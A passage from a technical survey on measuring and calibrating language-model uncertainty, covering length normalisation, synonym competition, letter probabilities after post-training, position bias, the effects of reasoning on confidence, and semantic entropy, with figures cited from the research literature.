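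Only the token "Business" involves a choice of topic, and the model gives it a third of the probability it gives "Sports". The other two tokens only complete the name, but they are so predictable that they raise the average.

The geometric mean is also not the probability of any event. Suppose a model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and then always completes them as "New York" and "Los Angeles". Each answer has a geometric mean of 0.71, and the two add up to 1.41. Such a score may still be well calibrated on some set of questions, but its definition doesn't guarantee this.

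Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense divide each label's geometric mean by the value it gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". This removes the advantage of labels that are predictable regardless of the input. Across eight datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt, the method raised Llama's average F1 (a classification score out of 100) to 63.5, from 54.2 with the product and 54.7 with the geometric mean alone. It did worse than the product on the two datasets with only four or five simple labels.

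Output length also distorts uncertainty scores for free text. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how several of these scores changed with the length of Llama 3.1 8B's output. On German-to-English translation, the product of the token probabilities made longer translations look less certain, while perplexity made them look more certain. Translation quality barely depended on length, so both trends were spurious. They correct for this by fitting a straight line to the scores as a function of length and keeping only how far each score lies above or below the line.

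That fix would discard useful information on other tasks. On grade-school mathematics problems, longer answers were less accurate because harder problems need more steps. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use answers of known quality to estimate how quality changes with length, then add that trend back. *TokUR* (2025) reports that length normalisation made wrong reasoning harder to detect on three sets of mathematics problems. A score based on length alone, with shorter answers counted as more trustworthy, was competitive with more elaborate methods.

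*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution, which seems fair. Whether it helps depends on the task, so anyone using it should check how accuracy varies with length on their own questions.

### When synonyms compete

An answer can also lose probability to other ways of expressing the same idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is also right but isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option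 was written as "U.S. of A."

Adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms would solve this, but nobody has a complete list of them. Holtzman and colleagues instead measure how much the question raises the probability of each option:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{short generic prompt})}$$

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the full prompt and its probability under a generic prompt. For "The bar closed because", the generic prompt is just "because". A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability under both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels.

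The ratio was the best method, or tied for best, on 62.5% of the test sets for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The accuracies below, in percent, show that it could also do considerably worse than the alternatives:

| Test | Product | Length-normalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
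| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The task in HellaSwag is to choose the best continuation of a passage, and many of the wrong options are strange sentences even without the passage. How natural an option sounds is therefore useful evidence, but the ratio divides it out.

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition between synonyms was the main reason the other methods did worse. To test this, they reversed questions about causes and effects, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option rather than the options themselves. This removes the competition, so the product's accuracy should have risen if competition had been lowering it. But its accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points across four sizes of GPT-3. For the largest, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the ratio scored 89.2% on the original questions. They suggest that the reversed questions read less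 naturally, but the result is weak support for their explanation.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound on the effect of competition between wordings. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total with "puddle" would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, competition can't change the chosen option when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

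Listing the options in the prompt is an easy way to reduce the probability that falls outside them. With one worked example and lettered options, nearly all the probability in all six models tested went to the listed answers. Accuracy rose with the probability on the options for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions, but curie and OPT 30B, two models trained only to predict text, were most accurate when the prompt left the options out.

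One of their experiments helps explain why. On MMLU, a broad exam, showing the options without the question raised the total probability on them from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points but improved accuracy by about 12. A high total on the listed options therefore mostly shows that the model has picked up the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that Holtzman's ratio helped when the prompt omitted the options but generally hurt the two strongest models. Because the ratio can exceed 1, it can rank answers but needs further calibration to serve as a confidence figure.

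### Scoring the same claim twice

A more recent method produces an actual probability. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, keep the claim fixed and change what comes before it. The model scores the claim once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones. The wording is identical both times, so any effect of rare words that is the same under both descriptions cancels. If half of all claims are true, Bayes' rule gives

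$$P(\text{true} \mid y) = \frac{q_{\text{factual}}(y)}{q_{\text{factual}}(y) + q_{\text{non-factual}}(y)}$$

where $q$ is the claim's probability under each description. In practice they use length-normalised values, which makes the result an approximation. A claim that scores 0.30 as a factual statement and 0.20 as a non-factual one gets a probability of 0.60.

On 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.567 for the product and 0.644 for perplexity. Its ECE (with 10 bins) was 0.115, compared with 0.129 for the product and 0.477 for perplexity, although the last figure depends on how perplexity was rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

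The practical gain is smaller than these comparisons suggest. The mean Brier score was 0.2405, only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every statement a probability of 50%. The ECE was lowest in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06, but the AUROC there was only about 0.6, so these forecasts are close to the "calibrated but useless" ones described earlier. Comparing identical wordings removes a source of noise but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

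### Separating ignorance from variety

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to tell the "lakes" kind of uncertainty from the "Finland" kind automatically. Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. They ran a small and a large model on the same text and looked at tokens where the small one was uncertain. They labelled that uncertainty epistemic (ignorance) if the large model was nearly certain, and aleatoric (variety) if the large model was uncertain too. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the small model's top guesses for the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while the large model was far more certain.

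They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations alone. The main test used tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. Of these, they kept only tokens on which the large model's entropy was either near zero (epistemic) or also between 2 and 3 bits (aleatoric). They also balanced the two classes and matched the preceding tokens, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning that uncertainty is high after a full stop.

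The probes were trained only on Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on Wikipedia and on three other kinds of text. The last column gives the AUROC of a threshold on the small model's entropy.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange | Entropy only, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
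| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Entropy does poorly partly because the test uses only tokens with similar entropy. The probes still show that the activations contain information that entropy leaves out about the kind of uncertainty. Their scores on code and forum posts make it less likely that they only learned Wikipedia's style.

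The probes' accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75% when Ahdritz and colleagues put the in-between cases back. On ordinary text, where the two classes are far from balanced, the probes missed too many epistemic tokens to be practical. The labels are also imperfect, because a fact that neither model has learned counts as aleatoric. Finally, a probe for uncertain tokens doesn't help when the small model is confidently wrong.

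Another method, similar to asking a model twice, needs no larger model. Suppose the small model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with Sweden (probability 0.4), Norway (0.4) or Europe (0.2), an entropy of 1.52 bits. The method puts each completed sentence in front of the original prompt in turn and measures the entropy again. If the sentence about Sweden raises Sweden to 0.9 and leaves 0.05 for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.57 bits. A large fall suggests that the model was missing a fact, since it copies the one it is given. On LLaMA models, this method gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. On Pythia models it was close to chance, apparently because they tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt.

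### From phrases to meanings

For many applications, the relevant event is a category such as "this patient needs urgent care", whatever words the model uses for it. Methods such as semantic entropy sample answers and then group the equivalent ones. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) instead fixes the categories and the phrases in each in advance. Dixon calls this assignment of phrases to categories a semantic map and illustrates it with a clinical example. The second column of probabilities below shows what might happen if the prompt were reworded without changing the information in it. Dixon gives new probabilities for only the two urgent phrases, and the table keeps the rest constant.

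| Phrase | Meaning | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent review | Urgent | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Immediate escalation | Urgent | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Routine follow-up | Routine | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Insufficient information | Insufficient information | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other responses | None of these | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The most probable phrase changes from "urgent review" to "immediate escalation", but "urgent" has a total of 0.60 both times.

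Dixon calls the 0.05 on other responses unexpressed mass, the probability of text that doesn't express any of the declared categories. To get probabilities that sum to one, the method divides the other totals by 0.95, which gives 0.63 for urgent, 0.26 for routine and 0.11 for insufficient information. It reports the 0.05 separately because the division can hide a large unexpressed mass. If urgent had only 0.08, the other two categories 0.02 between them, and other responses 0.90, the same calculation would make urgent look 80% likely.

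Let $e$ be the total error from misassigned phrases and inaccurate phrase probabilities, and let $m$ be the minimum total probability of the declared categories. Dixon proves that if $e < m$, the errors in the final category probabilities add up to at most $2e/m$. With $e = 0.03$, the bound is 0.075 when $m = 0.80$ and 0.30 when $m = 0.20$.

Unexpressed mass can include off-topic text, ambiguous replies and wordings that the map's designer didn't think of, so it is not the probability that every declared category is wrong. A large value is a reason to distrust the result or extend the map. Unexpressed mass also differs from "insufficient information", which is a category with its own probability.

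The 0.60 is the probability that the model writes something meaning that the patient needs urgent care. It is not yet a calibrated probability that the patient needs it, so Dixon fits a further correction on cases with known probabilities. In the clinical example, this might change the grouped figures to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

In one experiment, a model classified 200 short descriptions of financial markets as "risk-on", "mixed", "risk-off" or "unsure". Classifications based on phrase probabilities were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those based on confidence figures the model wrote out (95% interval for the difference: 1 to 13 points). Another experiment tested two small OpenAI models on simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. After calibration, the average error on 100 new cases was just under 0.04 for both models on the Jensen–Shannon scale, where 0 means identical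 distributions. Regions meant to contain the true probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. Calibration also raised the correlation between the entropy of the phrase probabilities and the true uncertainty from essentially zero to 0.74.

Rewording affected the estimates more than in the clinical example. They stayed within a preset margin for 93.8% of paraphrases with one model and 100% with the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the category definitions lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%, so grouping synonyms doesn't remove every effect of the prompt. The simulated cases also allowed only three answer codes for three categories, and these codes had more than 99.9999% of the probability. This left no synonyms to group and almost no unexpressed mass, so the method's accuracy on free text is still an open question.

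## Reading a probability when the answer is a single token

Labeling the options in a prompt A to D avoids competition between different wordings of the same answer. Each answer is then one token, so a single run of the network gives the probabilities of all four. This works well on base models. On most post-trained models, the probabilities are too high, and they can change with the order of the options, the format of the prompt and any reasoning before the letter.

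### Letters and renormalisation

The prompt contains the question and the options, written as "(A) Sydney", "(B) Canberra" and so on, and ends with "Answer:". A program reads the next-token probability of each letter and usually renormalises, dividing each probability by their total. Like Dixon's division over categories, this hides how much probability is on other tokens. B gets a confidence of 0.80 whether it has 0.72 out of a total of 0.90 on the letters or 0.072 out of 0.09.

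The other 0.91 in the second case may reflect the prompt more than doubt about all four options. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, expected the raw probabilities to reflect general uncertainty, but found that the total on the letters depended more on the prompt. They tried several prompts, each with three worked examples. One told the model to reply with only a letter. Another had no instructions and ended with "The correct answer is". The table gives the average total probability on the letters.

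| Model type | Told to reply with a letter | No instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Post-trained | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Both columns used the same questions, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gaps. Renormalising greatly improved calibration for one Mistral base model. So it makes sense to renormalise, but to check the total first, because a low total usually means the prompt needs fixing.

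Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that renormalising changed the ECE by 0.149 on average in their tests of small open models, which is more than many published differences between models.

Papers also differ on whether they score only the chosen letter or all of them. Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter 97% and the other three 1% each, and the chosen letter is right 70% of the time. The others are then each right 10% of the time on average. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.27 for the chosen letter and 0.09 for each of the others. Averaging over all four letters gives 0.135, so the same model looks twice as well calibrated.

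### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are often popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included five worked examples. The lettered format also gave better calibration than the default format of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in which an option can take several tokens. The models did much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, which a later section covers.

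They also looked briefly at models that Anthropic had tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These seemed badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Raising the temperature from 1 to $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising. In the example above, a temperature of 2.5 turns the 97% on the chosen letter into 68%, close to the 70% accuracy, and each 1% into 11%.

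One temperature worked for all three tests, which suggests that the tuning had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't repair.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known illustration of the problem, a pair of calibration plots for part of MMLU that include the probabilities of all four letters. The points for the base model lie close to the diagonal, while those for the post-trained model are clearly further from it. The report's text gives no calibration error for either model.

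Calibration still improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### P(True)

Letters can also provide a confidence for open-ended questions. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, then asked the model in a new prompt whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A, which is a single token however long the proposed answer is.

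The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without worked examples, P(True), the probability it gave to an answer being true, was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration, rather than the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and written-out mathematics than for short answers.

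Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. One explanation is that a model only makes mistakes that are plausible by its own estimate.

Post-training makes P(True) less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured P(True) on MMLU by asking about each listed option in turn. For Llama 3.1 70B, ECE rose from 0.027 in the base model to 0.113 in the post-trained model in its chat format. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.021 to 0.655. Müller and colleagues asked models about their own long answers to science questions. Many models gave a P(True) near 1 almost every time, with no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right.

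Part of the problem is that P(True) depends on who appears to have written the answer. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's, but a chat format marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Across six post-trained models, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 0.098 on average. This change is easy to make, but the reduction ranged from 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B to almost nothing for Qwen3 4B.

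### Letter probabilities after post-training

The same paper measured the calibration of the letter probabilities themselves on MMLU, using 10 bins. The last column below shows the ECE that the post-trained model in chat format would have if it put 100% on each answer it chose, calculated from its accuracy.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat format | 100% on every answer |
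|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

(The paper describes scoring all four letters, but the figures are too high for that, so they appear to cover only the chosen letter.)

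The Gemma and Qwen models have at least 80% of the error that constant certainty would produce, while the Llama models have a little over half. Llama 70B has a lower error than Llama 8B mostly because it is right more often. As a share of the error from constant certainty (the last column), their errors are almost the same, at 53% and 54%.

Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider set of models. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, although Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on mathematics and graduate-level science than on MMLU.

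They argue that no recalibration can help once the probabilities collapse like this, because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. The collapse alone doesn't show that. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 both look certain, but on a question with two options, a temperature of 5 turns them into 0.80 and 0.91. AUROC can measure discrimination, which is how well such differences separate right answers from wrong ones.

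Some post-trained models have lower calibration error. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which also used MMLU and 10 bins, measured an ECE of 0.038 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.118 and 0.167 in the table above. Post-training increased the error in all four of its pairs of base and post-trained models, to between 0.038 and 0.204. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models had ECEs from 0.085 to 0.497.

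The direction of the effect is well established for open models. Its size depends on the model and the set-up, so a published figure is a poor substitute for a test with the prompt that will be used. These measurements also don't cover the leading commercial models.

### Preferences for a letter or a position

A model may favour option D regardless of what it says. An obvious check is to count how often the model chooses each letter. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions.

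Counts like these need to be compared with the answer key. The system got 42 of the 50 questions right, so even if it answered D on all 8 that it got wrong, D was the correct answer at least 14 times. Its preference for D was therefore weaker than it looks from the raw counts.

A better test moves the correct answer to each position in turn. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports four runs of MMLU, with the correct answer always at A in the first, always at B in the second, and so on. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

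| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is the most biased, but Qwen3-235B is more biased than Qwen3-8B when they answer immediately, and only immediate answers give usable letter probabilities. The bias also depends on the language. GPT-5.2's difference was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

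Neither test can distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last place in the list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two by reversing the numbering of lists of up to 160 options. Models still favoured options near the top, so position mattered more than the labels.

The remedy is to ask the question several times with the options in a different order each time. *PageRecall* took a majority vote over three orders, which corrected two answers on its development questions. To estimate confidence, we can instead average each option's probability across the orders. If "Canberra" gets 0.80 as option A and 0.50 as option D, its average is 0.65, and the 0.30 difference suggests that neither figure is reliable by itself.

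### Sensitivity to format

Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, so results can depend on how the prompt handles the space. The prompt can end with "Answer:", so that the model's next token includes the space, or it can end with the space itself. *Mind the Gap* compared the two on 15 models and found accuracy differences of up to 11 percentage points. Including the space in the letter's token usually improved calibration too. For the Gemma 3 4B base model, it lowered the ECE from 0.074 to 0.017.

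Larger changes to the prompt can do more harm. With the space in the prompt, putting the options before the question lowered the Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy from 61% to 45% and raised its ECE from 0.026 to 0.068. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text in two short-text classification tasks, and accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points across five models. The same change made little difference on two reasoning tests. This sensitivity is easy to miss with one prompt, but running a few hundred questions through three or four versions should reveal it.

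### Reasoning before the letter

Step-by-step reasoning usually improves accuracy and, as the table from Li and colleagues shows, often reduces position bias. But it also changes what the letter's probability means. Let $q$ be the question and $r$ a piece of reasoning. The probability that the model will end up answering A is an average over everything it might write first:

$$p(A \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(A \mid q, r)$$

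The program reads only $p(A \mid q, r)$, the probability of A given the question $q$ and the reasoning $r$ that the model happened to produce. Suppose the model's reasoning concludes "so the answer is A" in half of runs and "so the answer is B" in the other half, and the model then gives the matching letter 99% probability. Every run shows 99% confidence, although the model picks each answer only about half the time.

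Experiments support this explanation. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) tested seven models on questions in 57 subjects. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter, especially when that letter was wrong, so both ECE and the Brier score got worse. In *Mind the Gap*, reasoning increased the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 64% to 70% but also raised its ECE from 0.005 to 0.038.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. After a first answer, the researchers asked for more reasoning and another answer, with the earlier text still in view. The probability of the first answer was meaningful, but from the second round onwards it was close to 1. Reasoning can have this effect without stating the answer word for word, as long as it points clearly to one conclusion.

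Models trained to reason differ in how they spread probability across the answer letters. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and gave its letter nearly all the probability. Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 covered several options in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities stayed spread out. Their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

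### Coins, dice and cards

Chance events have known odds, which can be compared with a model's probabilities. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek for random outcomes such as a coin flip, then repeated the requests with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". They sampled each request five times. The table gives the average probability of the outcome the model produced, first for the plain request and then for the explicit one.

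| Request | True odds | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0, then 0.999 | 1.0, then 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96, then 0.924 | 0.3, then 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4, then 0.13 | 0.6, then 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66, then 0.2 | 0.979, then 0.4 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek gave only possible outcomes and could explain the correct odds in conversation, but both always flipped heads and always rolled a 4. Asking for fairness moved GPT-4.1 towards the true odds in these four cases but made DeepSeek's die rolls and card draws more predictable.

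The coin-flip results clearly show that the models are poor substitutes for a random number generator. They are weaker evidence about the models' confidence in facts, because "heads" is an acceptable reply to "flip a coin" however often a model gives it. GPT-4.1 writes "heads" with probability 0.999, but that doesn't imply it believes the coin is biased. A prompt meant to get a forecast has to ask for the odds.

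When asked to roll a die, DeepSeek answered 4 in all ten samples. That would happen less than once in 2,000 tries if its probabilities of rolling a 4 really averaged about 0.3 and 0.59, so the service may have sampled from a sharper distribution than the one it reported.

### Which services return token probabilities

Anyone running an open model can read all its logits. Commercial services return less, usually as "logprobs", the logarithms of the probabilities. In late 2025, according to Toney-Wails and Wails, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens. An answer letter outside the top 20 is missing from the output, but its probability isn't necessarily zero.

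Access to logprobs is more restricted for reasoning models. According to OpenAI's reference page for *Create chat completion*, support for settings can vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and expects most of the GPT-5 series to return it. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user got logprobs from those two models by turning reasoning off, but not when also requiring a fixed output format, which classification programs often need.

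Logprobs don't work through the OpenAI-compatible interface for Google's Gemini, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. Google's own interface may not have this restriction.

Forum posts are weak evidence and go out of date quickly, so it is safest to send a test request to the intended model, with the intended settings, before designing a system around logprobs. If the service does not return them, one can still ask the same question many times and count how often each letter is the answer. With 100 samples, a true probability of 0.70 would typically produce an estimate between 0.65 and 0.75. For a reasoning model, counting also averages over different chains of reasoning, whereas the probability of the final letter in one response reflects only that response's reasoning.

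## Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning

Counting repeated samples is easy when the answers are multiple-choice letters. With free text, a program has to recognise that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer. Once it has grouped the samples by meaning, it can measure how spread out they are (semantic entropy) or treat the share of the most common meaning as a probability (semantic confidence). Semantic confidence is well calibrated in nearly all base models that answer directly, but post-training and step-by-step reasoning often make it less well calibrated. Neither measure can detect an error that a model repeats in every sample.

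### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The later version works like this:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Go through the answers in order. For each one, ask a second model whether it entails (logically implies) the first member of an existing group, and whether that member entails it in return. Include the question in the comparison, because "Canberra" is not a claim without it.
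3. If entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the entropy.

For a question $x$ and groups $c$, the last step is

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x)$$

When a service doesn't return token probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group for $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well. Here it is on ten invented answers to "What is the capital of Australia?":

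| Sampled answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | 2 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra. | 2 | Canberra |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 1 | Canberra |
| Australia's capital is Canberra. | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney. | 1 | Sydney |

The entropy is 2.45 bits if every wording counts as a separate outcome, but only 0.47 bits if answers are grouped by meaning, because the meanings split nine to one. Suppose instead that the model dates an obscure battle to six different years, which come up 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The entropy is then 2.45 bits over both wordings and meanings.

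Published values of semantic entropy are not always comparable. The 2023 paper's formula for sampled answers averages $-\log P(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For the Canberra answers, that formula would give 1.74 bits instead of 0.47.

### The early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters, on trivia questions. Its ten samples per question contained 3.89 different meanings on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.83, but simply counting the meanings achieved 0.79.

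Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods more widely, using six chat models from 2023 and five question sets. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. They left out the passages that normally accompany some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study.

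"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" aims to catch only confabulations, which it defines as wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The paper excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

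A long passage must first be split into claims, because two sampled biographies of the same person may cover different parts of a life without disagreeing. A program split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into factual claims. For each claim, it wrote questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. On 150 claims labelled by hand, this average detected errors better than a version of P(True) did.

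*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that semantic entropy is the aleatoric term of the split described in the first section, applied to meanings. It measures the spread of one model's answers, not the disagreement between models. A spread of meanings still suggests ignorance when a question has one right answer, which explains the good results on trivia, but not when many answers are right, as with "Name a type of fish".

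### From an entropy to a probability

Semantic confidence, which is 0.9 in the example, can be read as the probability that "Canberra" is right, but the entropy of 0.47 bits can't. Entropy can also differ when semantic confidence is the same. A 0.6/0.4 split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6 on one meaning and 0.1 on each of four others has an entropy of 1.77 bits, though semantic confidence is 0.6 in both cases.

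Kuhn and colleagues avoided calibration measures because these would have required the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer. With sampling, a program only has to group the wordings that the model produces.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe the grouping with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and an answer and returns one of a fixed number of classes. In their experiments on general questions, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and then grouped the short answers that matched, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" fell into one class. For mathematics, a program extracted the final number or expression.

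The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of all the strings that $B$ puts in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Let $k^*$ be the most probable class. A model is $B$-calibrated (in full, $B$-confidence-calibrated) if, for every $c$, the correct answer belongs to class $k^*$ in a fraction $c$ of the questions where $\pi_x(k^*) = c$. The definition allows any $B$. If $B$ returns the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the definition covers the letter probabilities in the previous section. A model can be calibrated for one $B$ and badly calibrated for another.

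The probability is for the most common answer, which may not be the one a user sees. If a chatbot draws one sample and prints a less common answer, such as "Sydney", the confidence of 0.9 doesn't apply to it.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model give its common answers more often, which usually raises semantic confidence even when the top answer is no more likely to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled at temperature 1.

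### Why predicting tokens can calibrate meanings

Nothing in a base model's training refers to meanings, so good calibration at that level needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues start theirs from a theorem about log loss.

Take all the questions on which a model has semantic confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the fraction on which its most common answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top class by $e^t$ and rescale so that the total is one again. Within each class, the wordings keep their relative probabilities. The average change in log loss therefore depends only on the classes:

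$$\Delta L(t) = -a\,t + \ln\!\big(c\,e^t + 1 - c\big)$$

The slope of this curve at $t=0$ is $c - a$, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the gap is zero, $t=0$ is the lowest point, because the curve is convex. If the model is overconfident, a small negative $t$ reduces the loss, and if it is underconfident, a small positive $t$ does.

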